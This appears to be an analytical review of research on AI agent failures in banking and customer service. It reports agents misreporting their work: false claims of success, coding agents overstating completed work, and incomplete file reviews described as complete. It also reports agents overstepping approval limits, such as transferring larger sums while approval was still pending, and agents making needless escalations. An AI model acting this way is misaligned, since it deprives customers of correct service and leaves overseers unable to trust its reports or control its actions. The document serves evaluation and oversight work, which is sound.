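In 15 of 32 attempts, the agent left the $275 out of the calculation and paid Ava 0.40 × $59,000 − $7,000 = $16,600. Ava got $165 too much and the other two partners got too little. The payments still added up to $40,000, so checking the total would not have revealed the error. Gemini made this mistake in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, while Opus and Sol never did.

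The most consistent failure was in a supplier-payment task, which accounted for 32 of the 226 wrong decisions. In all 32 attempts, the agent ordered more than the customer's credit facility allowed. The limit was $40,000, but $11,313.78 of existing borrowing and $21,000 of other commitments left $7,686.22. In 31 attempts the agent ordered $19,000, the amount available if the existing borrowing is ignored. Rupawalla traced one of Sol's attempts and found that it had retrieved the loan record showing the borrowing, then omitted that amount.

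Agents also applied revised instructions unevenly in the multi-turn tasks. In a review of a borrower's loan conditions, every attempt included an amendment. Opus and Grok carried it into all the required records and instructions in all eight attempts, Gemini in seven and Sol in four. In another task, one Grok attempt correctly reported that the bank had approved a fee waiver of $138.40 but left instructions that allowed loan-servicing staff to waive $250.

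### Tasks that needed another person

Several tasks required the agent to bring in someone else and specified when this was necessary. At a bank, an agent would often have to judge that for itself.

The Brenneman task is the closest to ChatSee's example. The agent had to hold some funds and arrange for staff to verify the beneficiary's wire instructions. Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, and Opus and Grok in one each. Across the four models, 20 of 32 attempts lacked this step. Holding the money prevents an immediate loss, but the payment can't properly go ahead until someone checks the instructions.

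In a refund task at Ashbrook, one account needed directions from a co-owner, and the agent had to ask the Deposit Operations team to obtain them. Agents got the main decision right in 21 of 32 attempts, but completed the required actions in only 11 of those. The task required other actions too, so it is unclear how many of the other ten attempts left out this request.

Agents sometimes recognized that they needed an answer from a person and acted without it. In the Halvorsen task, the agent had correctly worked out that $10,105.91 remained from the sale of a truck. The customer wanted some of it kept for payroll and the rest paid toward a credit line, but hadn't said how much to keep. In one Grok attempt, the agent asked, waited for an answer, and was told $6,000. In another, it moved the full amount into the customer's operating account while acknowledging that it had no figure for payroll.

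Others requested approval but didn't wait for it. One Gemini attempt had permission to release $43,650 from a reserve, then found evidence that supported $51,800. It submitted a new request, saw that the request was still pending, and transferred the larger amount anyway. The approval came about three minutes later. Rupawalla audited nine tasks for such problems and found that 41 of the 255 attempts that carried out an action requiring approval lacked a matching one. Five of those 41 were payments slightly below the approved amount.

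Grok had no approval violations in 67 such attempts, although it left the largest share of correct single-turn decisions incomplete. With only four models, this may be a coincidence. But a bank that changes its agent's instructions to get more cases finished should check whether the agent then makes more payments without approval.

### Similar gaps in other tests

Other benchmarks also found that agents can decide correctly but leave the work incomplete. In a policy-review task from *Harness-Bench* (2026), 64 of 70 combinations of model and harness got the main rulings right. In 21 runs, the agent correctly asked for further review of a case with a missing receipt, but left an exception out of the policy clauses it had to cite.

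*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both judging actions and carrying them out. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, correctly said whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action in 97.7% of cases. When it had to investigate and then take a single action itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of cases. The two tests used different cases, so the gap may partly reflect harder tasks. Agents in this study often stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had the necessary evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. In the McBride task, by contrast, the agent failed after it had reached the right answer. A reminder to complete the follow-up might help that agent, but it wouldn't help one that hadn't finished investigating.

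*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service more directly, using seven mostly older models and a simulated customer. In the banking tasks, which include disputes over unauthorized payments, 132 of 140 runs (94.29%) reached the right outcome, but only 8 (5.71%) also met every process requirement. In the paper's main example, two agents file the same dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. US rules require banks to give that notice when they ask for written confirmation of an oral report.

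The missing case in ChatSee's example would count as a wrong outcome here, and only 8 of the 140 banking runs ended in a wrong outcome. Software submitted each request once the customer had confirmed the agent's draft, which made a missing case less likely. The process standard was also strict, since one missed requirement failed the whole run. Across the benchmark's six fields, 466 runs reached the right outcome by a faulty process, and a language model acting as judge was the only grader to reject 329 of them. On 120 traces labeled by an expert, about 95% of the judge's failing verdicts were correct, but Yu and colleagues had used the same traces to refine the judge.

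## Agents that report success when they have failed

Bank-World could count unfinished work because its software checked the simulated bank's records. Many companies rely instead on error messages, customers' complaints and the agent's own account, and all three can miss a failure. The hardest failure to notice is a false success, in which an agent reports that a task is done when the system's state shows that it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the system's state in two test environments. False successes made up about 36% of the failures in one and 75.8% in the other, though the second figure covers only agents that explicitly reported success or failure.

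### Failures without an error message

A tool can return a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs. Ten of them ignored a wrong filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst count was 691 times too high. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault when two other kinds were included.

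A bank's agent could have the same problem. Suppose a customer made 40 card payments in March, three of them abroad. The agent requests the number of foreign payments, but the payment system ignores the word "foreign" and returns 40. Nothing in that reply looks wrong, but requesting the number of domestic payments and the total would reveal the error. The system would return 40 each time, when the foreign and domestic payments should add up to the total. Dip and colleagues built a check that works this way.

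Warning agents that a result had failed a check did little to stop them from using it. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault, and in 70.1% when they were warned. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that they couldn't determine the count, the figure fell to 18.2%. Software that withheld the suspect number cut it to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then gave no count.

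*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much an error message helps agents notice a tool failure. Each test run contained at most one fault, and a language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be luck. An added instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it. The six models tested were small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and current agents may notice more failures.

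An agent that misses a quiet fault will often finish the task and report that all went well.

### Checking a refund against the database

Advani took most of the runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records. Software then compares the final database with the one a correct run should produce. The eight model families made 9,876 runs, and 1,730 of them failed.

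Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a person counted as admissions of failure. A message with both or neither counted as ambiguous. A person who checked 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The message contains a claim of success and no admission of failure. The database should therefore contain the new reservation and a $686 refund, but it has no record of either. The run fails, and the verdict is a false success. Other combinations would give different verdicts:

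| Agent's last message | What the database contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refund has been processed | Refund and new reservation | True success |
| The refund has been processed | Neither | False success |
| I cannot process the refund | Neither | Honest failure |
| The refund has been processed | Refund, but the old reservation | False success |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The agent's claim about the refund is true, but the run fails because the whole database has to match, so the label makes the claim look worse than it was.

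Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (35.6%) were false successes, 753 (43.5%) were honest failures and 361 (20.9%) were ambiguous. If all the ambiguous cases were also false successes, false successes would make up 56% of failures. Most runs succeeded, so false successes were 6.2% of all runs.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. Advani read that model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. Results from one model don't show that reasoning causes false reports, but reasoning didn't prevent them here.

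False successes made up almost half of the failures at the airline and the shop, but only 3% at the phone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check reduces false claims of success. That is plausible, but the phone company's tasks also differ in other ways, and it was the only setting in the study where the customer could do this.

### The 75.8% figure from AppWorld

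The second environment, AppWorld, has simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes a task, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, and separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. Comparing the agent's report with the test results is less ambiguous here because nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two, which sometimes reported failure, wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs. In 1,425 of these (75.8%), the status was "success".

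The same two designs also ended 1,042 runs without writing any status. Counting those as failures lowers the share of false successes to 49%. But 71% of the 2,014 runs that the agents marked "success" had failed, which matters more to anyone relying on their reports. All four models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, date from 2024 or earlier, so the 71% figure is a poor estimate for current agents.

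False successes made up 88.2% of the counted failures on easy tasks and 70.1% on the hardest ones. On easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made fewer tool calls than those that reported failure, which suggests that they stopped too early.

### Why judges missed these cases

A company could have an LLM judge read each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested such judges using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

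None of the five judge models scored above 0.64 on tau2-bench with any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 without the agent's last message and 0.58 with it. Even when it also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored only 0.63. Judges tended to rate confidently worded runs as more complete, whatever the outcome, so they were misled by the same message as the customer.

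A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns from labeled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, its versions scored 0.83 to 0.85. Scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, one version recovered to about 0.79 to 0.83. A bank would therefore need labeled examples of its own false successes, which are hard for it to find.

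On AppWorld, a detector that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95. Runs that ended after repeatedly reading data, such as a list of payments, were often false successes. Repeated attempts to place an order were more typical of failures that the agent reported.

Every AppWorld run in this test had failed, so the 0.95 measures only how well the detector separated false successes from failures the agent reported, which the status field already does. The test doesn't show whether the detector could separate false successes from true ones, which is what a company needs. The best judge's 0.54 on AppWorld has the same problem, since a judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would score about 0.5.

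Advani also reports that reviewing the riskiest 10% of tau2-bench runs would catch 72% of false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision figures imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the detector's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the detector's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the better comparison.

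### Overstated success in coding agents' reports

The judges in that study were also older models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, published in November, got much better results from GPT-6 Astra. They first worked out what coding agents misreport, using the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues had already searched for misreported work. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it, and could classify 339 claims:

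| Type of unfaithful claim | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observation, such as a wrong count | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims have more than one label. In 110 claims in the largest group, agents said that work was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, they promised behavior that the code didn't deliver under some condition, and in 56 they treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof that a feature worked.

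In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the developer wanted to update hadn't changed. The developer discovered the error only because the pull request still showed conflicts. A user also caught the agent that reported 10 of 10 tasks complete despite a missing database column.

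The 69.3% is a share of the errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a faulty explanation, so overstated success may be overrepresented among them. For a less selective estimate, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the preceding work and told it to check the claims for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave it the same records but only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. More detailed instructions therefore seem to help a lot, although the newer model probably explains part of the gap between these results and those of Advani's judges.

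In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. It beat the best judge by a modest 0.086 AUROC on average across three small open models. A bank with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't run such a detector, because it couldn't see the model's internal activity.

Newer agents still overstate their work, at least on long reviews. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The researchers checked each agent's tool calls to see what it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, although all the files fit within its input limit and no tool was deliberately broken.

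Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap. Across models, the combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates shouldn't be applied to short, routine jobs.

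### How long failures stayed silent

Benchmarks end after each task, so they can't show how long a failure would go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Between April and early June 2026, the system had 22 incidents in which something was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator looked normal.

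In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file that also controlled the system's behavior. From then on, the model answered every message with a code that the system removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal.

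A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, caught almost none. This is partly by definition, because a failure that a test caught immediately wouldn't have been silent.

Wu classifies four of the 22 incidents as fabrication. In one, error messages got into the material for a nightly summary, and the model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu traces all four incidents to faults in the system around the model. A reviewer who classified incidents by their final effect would therefore count four hallucinations (18%), while one who classified them by their first cause might count none.

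Wu also examined whether automated checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them, but checks added afterward would largely block 13 from recurring. This somewhat supports Sarukkai's idea that a record of past failures helps prevent repeats. However, the evidence comes from one system, whose owner and an AI assistant judged their own checks. The study also leaves out any failure that was still silent when it ended, so failures may stay silent for longer than the 60-day maximum it found.

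### How often users give no sign

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for users' reactions to failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 classed 62,557 of the conversations as failures. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these, visibly reacted in 12%, and reacted to some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%.

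Silence doesn't always mean the user was fooled. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer in the chat. Among failed conversations with several messages, 50% showed no sign of the failure, which may be a better estimate for a customer who is still talking to a bank's agent.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because no user was there to react to the new answers.

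These conversations were with a chatbot that mostly answered questions, and many of the silent failures were confident wrong answers that the user accepted. Hallucinations, like unfinished work, can therefore go unreported.

### What complaints and state checks would count

A collection built from complaints and error logs will contain too few false successes. Suppose a bank's agent fails in 1,000 cases. In 450 it falsely reports success, and in the other 550 it admits the failure or a tool returns an error. If the bank uses complaints and logs to find failures, and catches only 20% of the false successes but 80% of the other failures, it collects 90 + 440 = 530 cases. False successes make up 17% of the collection, although they are 45% of all failures.

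ChatSee draws on interaction logs and live systems as well as complaints, so it may miss fewer of these failures than a collection built from complaints alone. It is unclear whether including the missing cases would add more to the hallucinations or to the execution and escalation failures. ChatSee could count a false report of success as a hallucination or as an execution failure, and wrong answers that nobody noticed would add to the hallucinations.

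Checking the final state of the system would find many of the missing cases. A bank doesn't have an answer key for each customer, as a benchmark does, but it can check whether the agent did what it claimed. If the agent says it refunded $686, software can search for a $686 credit to that customer's card. The bank could do this for every chat, including chats nobody complained about, and calculate how often the agent claims to have done something it didn't do.

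Such a check would miss failures that don't show up in the records. An agent that claims to have read 30 documents but opened only 20 may leave the database in the same state as one that read all 30, and only the trace would show the difference. The final state can also pass its tests and still be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which focuses on code that passes its tests but doesn't meet security requirements, identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security-focused tasks. In the refund case, the $686 credit could be in the database even if the customer wasn't entitled to it.

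## When an agent should hand a case to a person

A bank's records can confirm that its agent issued a refund, but not that the agent was right to handle the case alone. An agent can err by handing a case over too late or never, or by handing over a case it could have finished. ChatSee's single figure of 31.1% for resolution and escalation failures doesn't show which error is more common or how much harm each does. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for weighing the two errors, under which an agent should escalate when its expected cost of being wrong exceeds the cost of a person's time. A field experiment at Alibaba suggests that timing matters too, because staff who took over after customers had become frustrated got poor results.

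### Missed and needless handovers

When the bank customer reports a suspicious payment and never reaches a person, the agent has missed a necessary handover. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to bad suggestions, gives an example of the opposite error, an unnecessary transfer. A simulated airline customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent checks the reservation, finds that policy forbids a refund, and explains this. When the customer replies, "Are you calling me a liar?" and demands a supervisor, the agent transfers the chat.

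*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) lists "unnecessary escalation" among the ways customer-service agents fail. This transfer arguably counts, because the agent had already given the correct answer. Some airlines might disagree, since the customer asked for a supervisor.

Because an agent can avoid missed handovers by constantly asking for help, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, scored both errors in coding and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, which the agent could recover only by asking a simulated person. Recall is the share of these gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a real gap. The score combines them:

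score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. A simple average would have given it 44%.

The models failed in different ways. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, though 55% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

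Newer models do much better. In the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4, apparently as percentages of tasks completed. An agent can't complete a task without filling every gap, so the newer models must miss far fewer gaps. But the ranking doesn't show how many needless questions they ask.

### The cost rule

The rule in *Act or Escalate?* needs three quantities:

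- p, the probability that the agent's decision is right
- c_w, the cost of a wrong decision
- c_l, the labor cost of handing the case to a person

If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l. It should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_l, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

Suppose a bank's agent has to decide whether a disputed payment qualifies for a refund. A wrong decision costs $200 on average, and a person's review costs $8, so the agent should escalate if it is less than 1 − 8/200 = 96% likely to be right. At 90%, acting alone has an expected cost of 0.10 × $200 = $20, which is more than the cost of a review. At 98%, the expected cost is $4, so a review would waste money.

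The threshold depends on the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review, so the same agent needs different thresholds for different jobs. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If a mistake costs $10 and a review still costs $8, the threshold is 20%, and the agent should go ahead whenever its confidence is above that, even if it is probably wrong.

An agent can apply this rule perfectly and still choose badly, because it has only an estimate of p. If it is overconfident and believes it is 98% likely to be right when the truth is 90%, it acts at an expected cost of $20 instead of spending $8 on a review, which wastes $12. If it is underconfident and believes 90% when the truth is 98%, it spends $8 on a review when acting would have had an expected cost of $4, which wastes $4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction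 raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further.

The rule assumes the person always gets the case right. If staff are right only with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the threshold falls to q − c_l / c_w. With q at 95%, the bank's threshold would be 91% instead of 96%. A bank with poorly trained staff should therefore let its agent keep more cases.

### How eight models decided

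DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families, using records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two movies a viewer would rate higher. The researchers report a fifth task, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, separately. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the record, so in the loan task a model could score well by repeating lenders' bad decisions.

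Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction, usually with a hint about how accurate that prediction was likely to be. One hint was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the hint rose, but they switched from escalating to acting at very different points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases:

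| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right, according to the fitted line. Neither size nor family predicts the threshold, since GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are 38 points apart.

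None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models weren't given the costs of errors and reviews in these runs. But a bank that doesn't specify those costs gets whatever threshold its model has. An agent with GPT-5-mini's 53% threshold would usually act on a refund decision that was only 60% likely to be right, at an expected cost of $80 instead of $8.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint of 85% accuracy, they took 85% as its estimate. The method is rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the accuracy in the hint rose.

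By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A bank that checked only the average would miss both problems, and could hand over cases needlessly in one job and fail to hand over cases that need a person in another.

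### What improved the decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
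| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs on its own had no effect on Qwen but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, although the paper's introduction says it has no effect. The combination worked best for both models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got even better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost and choosing accordingly. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, including in the movie task, which it hadn't trained on.

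This shows that a small model can learn the arithmetic, but getting the accuracy right is harder. Without the hint, the trained model made up an incorrect accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It made the right choice in about 84% of hotel and loan cases across all cost ratios, but in only 48% to 68% at the four-to-one ratio, where the exact accuracy matters more.

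The bank could estimate how accurate the agent will be on a new report of a suspicious payment by checking the agent's past decisions on the same type of case. If the agent had been right in 930 of 1,000 card disputes, or 93%, it would fall below the 96% threshold and should escalate all card disputes. The bank might then find a narrower group, such as small disputes with a matching receipt, in which the agent was right 99% of the time and could act alone.

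Models may also learn to notice what they don't know. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones, without accuracy hints. Precision and recall improved, and training on database tasks also helped with coding. It is unclear whether this would carry over to customer service, where the missing information may be a customer's fear or a policy the agent has misread.

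### Alibaba's experiment with real customers

The cost rule treats escalation as one choice at one moment. In a live chat, the agent can escalate at any message, and the customer may be much angrier by the thirtieth than at the third. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, using a randomized experiment run in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace.

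Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to two groups. In the second half of August, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while answering other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were standard enough for the agent. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first half of August, before the agent was in use, to the second half.

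The agent shortened the chats it was eligible to handle by about 15% and lowered their average rating by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. A second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found a significant rise of 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether issues got resolved, but these results are also consistent with it making resolution slightly less likely.

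The workers' other chats became about 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09, possibly because workers with an AI agent switched away from the customers in them less often. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

### When Alibaba's workers took over

Two monitoring programs could trigger a handover. One looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and the other for signs of frustration. Workers could also step in on their own judgment. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled alone, so that both began with a similar issue, mood and urgency. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches:

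| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged frustration | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

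When the agent couldn't handle a request, a person could take over with no measurable loss of quality, although the chat took longer. When a person took over because the software had flagged frustration, the chat took 50% longer than a matched chat, and the customer was more likely to come back and gave a much lower rating. Workers who stepped in on their own judgment did better, though ratings still fell.

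Timing may explain the difference. The frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat, while workers and the other monitoring program usually acted earlier. Workers also seem to have put less effort into the late cases. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after a frustration alert and about 10 after the other handovers. A language model rated them as proactive in 44% of the chats with frustration alerts, compared with 57% or 58% of the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they couldn't win back, but there may also be less left to ask late in a chat.

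The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from late handovers. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but not the type of handover. In all 954 chats the customer became frustrated, while the matched chats only began the same way, and many of them presumably went smoothly. Some of the 954 customers would have become frustrated with a human worker too. Workers may also have stepped in where they saw a good chance of helping. A cleaner test would trigger the frustration alert earlier for a random subset of customers and compare the outcomes.

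Even so, delay could raise the bank's costs. Suppose staff can solve 95% of cases that arrive early but only 80% of those that arrive late. For a case the agent can't solve, an early handover costs an average of $8 + 0.05 × $200 = $18, and a late one costs $8 + 0.20 × $200 = $48. The review labor costs $8 either way, but the delay adds $30.

The chats without a handover are harder to interpret. Customers rated them 0.86 lower than the matched chats but came back no more often, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. But some of these customers may have needed a person and given up. The researchers didn't check how many of the 3,874 chats should have gone to a worker, or how many of the 7,195 handovers were unnecessary, so neither error rate can be calculated from the study.

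### A triage agent for customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on both errors for an agent whose job is similar to the one in ChatSee's example. The British bank NatWest designed the agent for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case and routes it to the appropriate team. A separate component checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable. If it finds one, it directs the customer to another channel, such as a specialist phone line.

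Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for these handovers. Precision is the share of handovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handovers that the agent made. If 100 customers need a person and the agent hands over 90 of them plus 10 others, both measures are 90%. Ten customers don't get the help they need, and staff receive ten unnecessary cases.

The tests used synthetic scenarios. To test classification, the researchers built about 3,000 cases in which language models imitated customers from old phone transcripts. To test handovers, they used a set of phrases that should trigger one. These phrases are probably easier to recognize than real distress, because someone like ChatSee's bank customer might only describe a payment and wait politely for help. The paper also doesn't report exact precision or recall, or the number of handover tests.

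Precision can also drop sharply outside a test, because it depends on how many customers need a person. Both rows below assume an agent that catches 90% of necessary handovers and wrongly hands over 10% of the other customers:

| 1,000 chats | Need a person | Correct handovers | Needless handovers | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced test | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Live service | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

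The agent behaves the same way in both rows, but in the live service two of every three handovers are unnecessary. That may be worthwhile for fraud victims, since a missed case can be very expensive. The bank would still need enough staff to take the extra calls.

NatWest's results also suggest that frustration is hard to measure automatically. Human experts and GPT-4.1 both gave yes-or-no ratings of the agent's conversations. Their ratings matched in 79% to 92% of cases on matters such as compliance and factual accuracy, but in only about 60% on empathy and on whether the chat was likely to frustrate a customer. On a yes-or-no question, 60% may be little better than chance. A newer model might do better, but a bank that wanted to catch frustration earlier than Alibaba did would have to test this first.

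### What an escalation figure should include

An informative figure would report missed and needless handovers separately, because adding them together can be misleading. Suppose two agents each handle 10,000 chats, and 400 of those customers need a person:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed handovers | 100 | 20 |
| Needless handovers | 50 | 900 |
| Total errors | 150 | 920 |
| Cost at $200 per miss and $8 per needless review | $20,400 | $11,200 |

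Agent B makes six times as many errors but costs only slightly more than half as much. Customer complaints would probably make Agent B look better too, because few people complain about reaching a person too easily. But if a mistake cost only $20, Agent A would be cheaper, at $2,400 compared with $7,600 for Agent B.

Reviewers also need different samples to find the two errors. To find missed handovers, they have to read chats that the agent kept, including those that seemed to end well. They can find needless handovers by asking the staff who received the cases whether the agent could have finished them. Both checks need a written policy on which cases a person should handle, like the instructions in Bank-World's tasks.

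The figure should also show how long customers waited, from the message that first made a handover necessary until a person replied. This includes time in the queue, which Agent B's 900 needless handovers would lengthen for everyone else. ChatSee lists delayed escalation as a failure, but its public figures don't show which handovers were late and which never happened, or whether needless ones count. If a bank recorded only whether a person eventually took over, it would count a customer who reached the fraud team after 30 messages as a success, even if the money had left the account by the tenth.

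## Which failures have done harm

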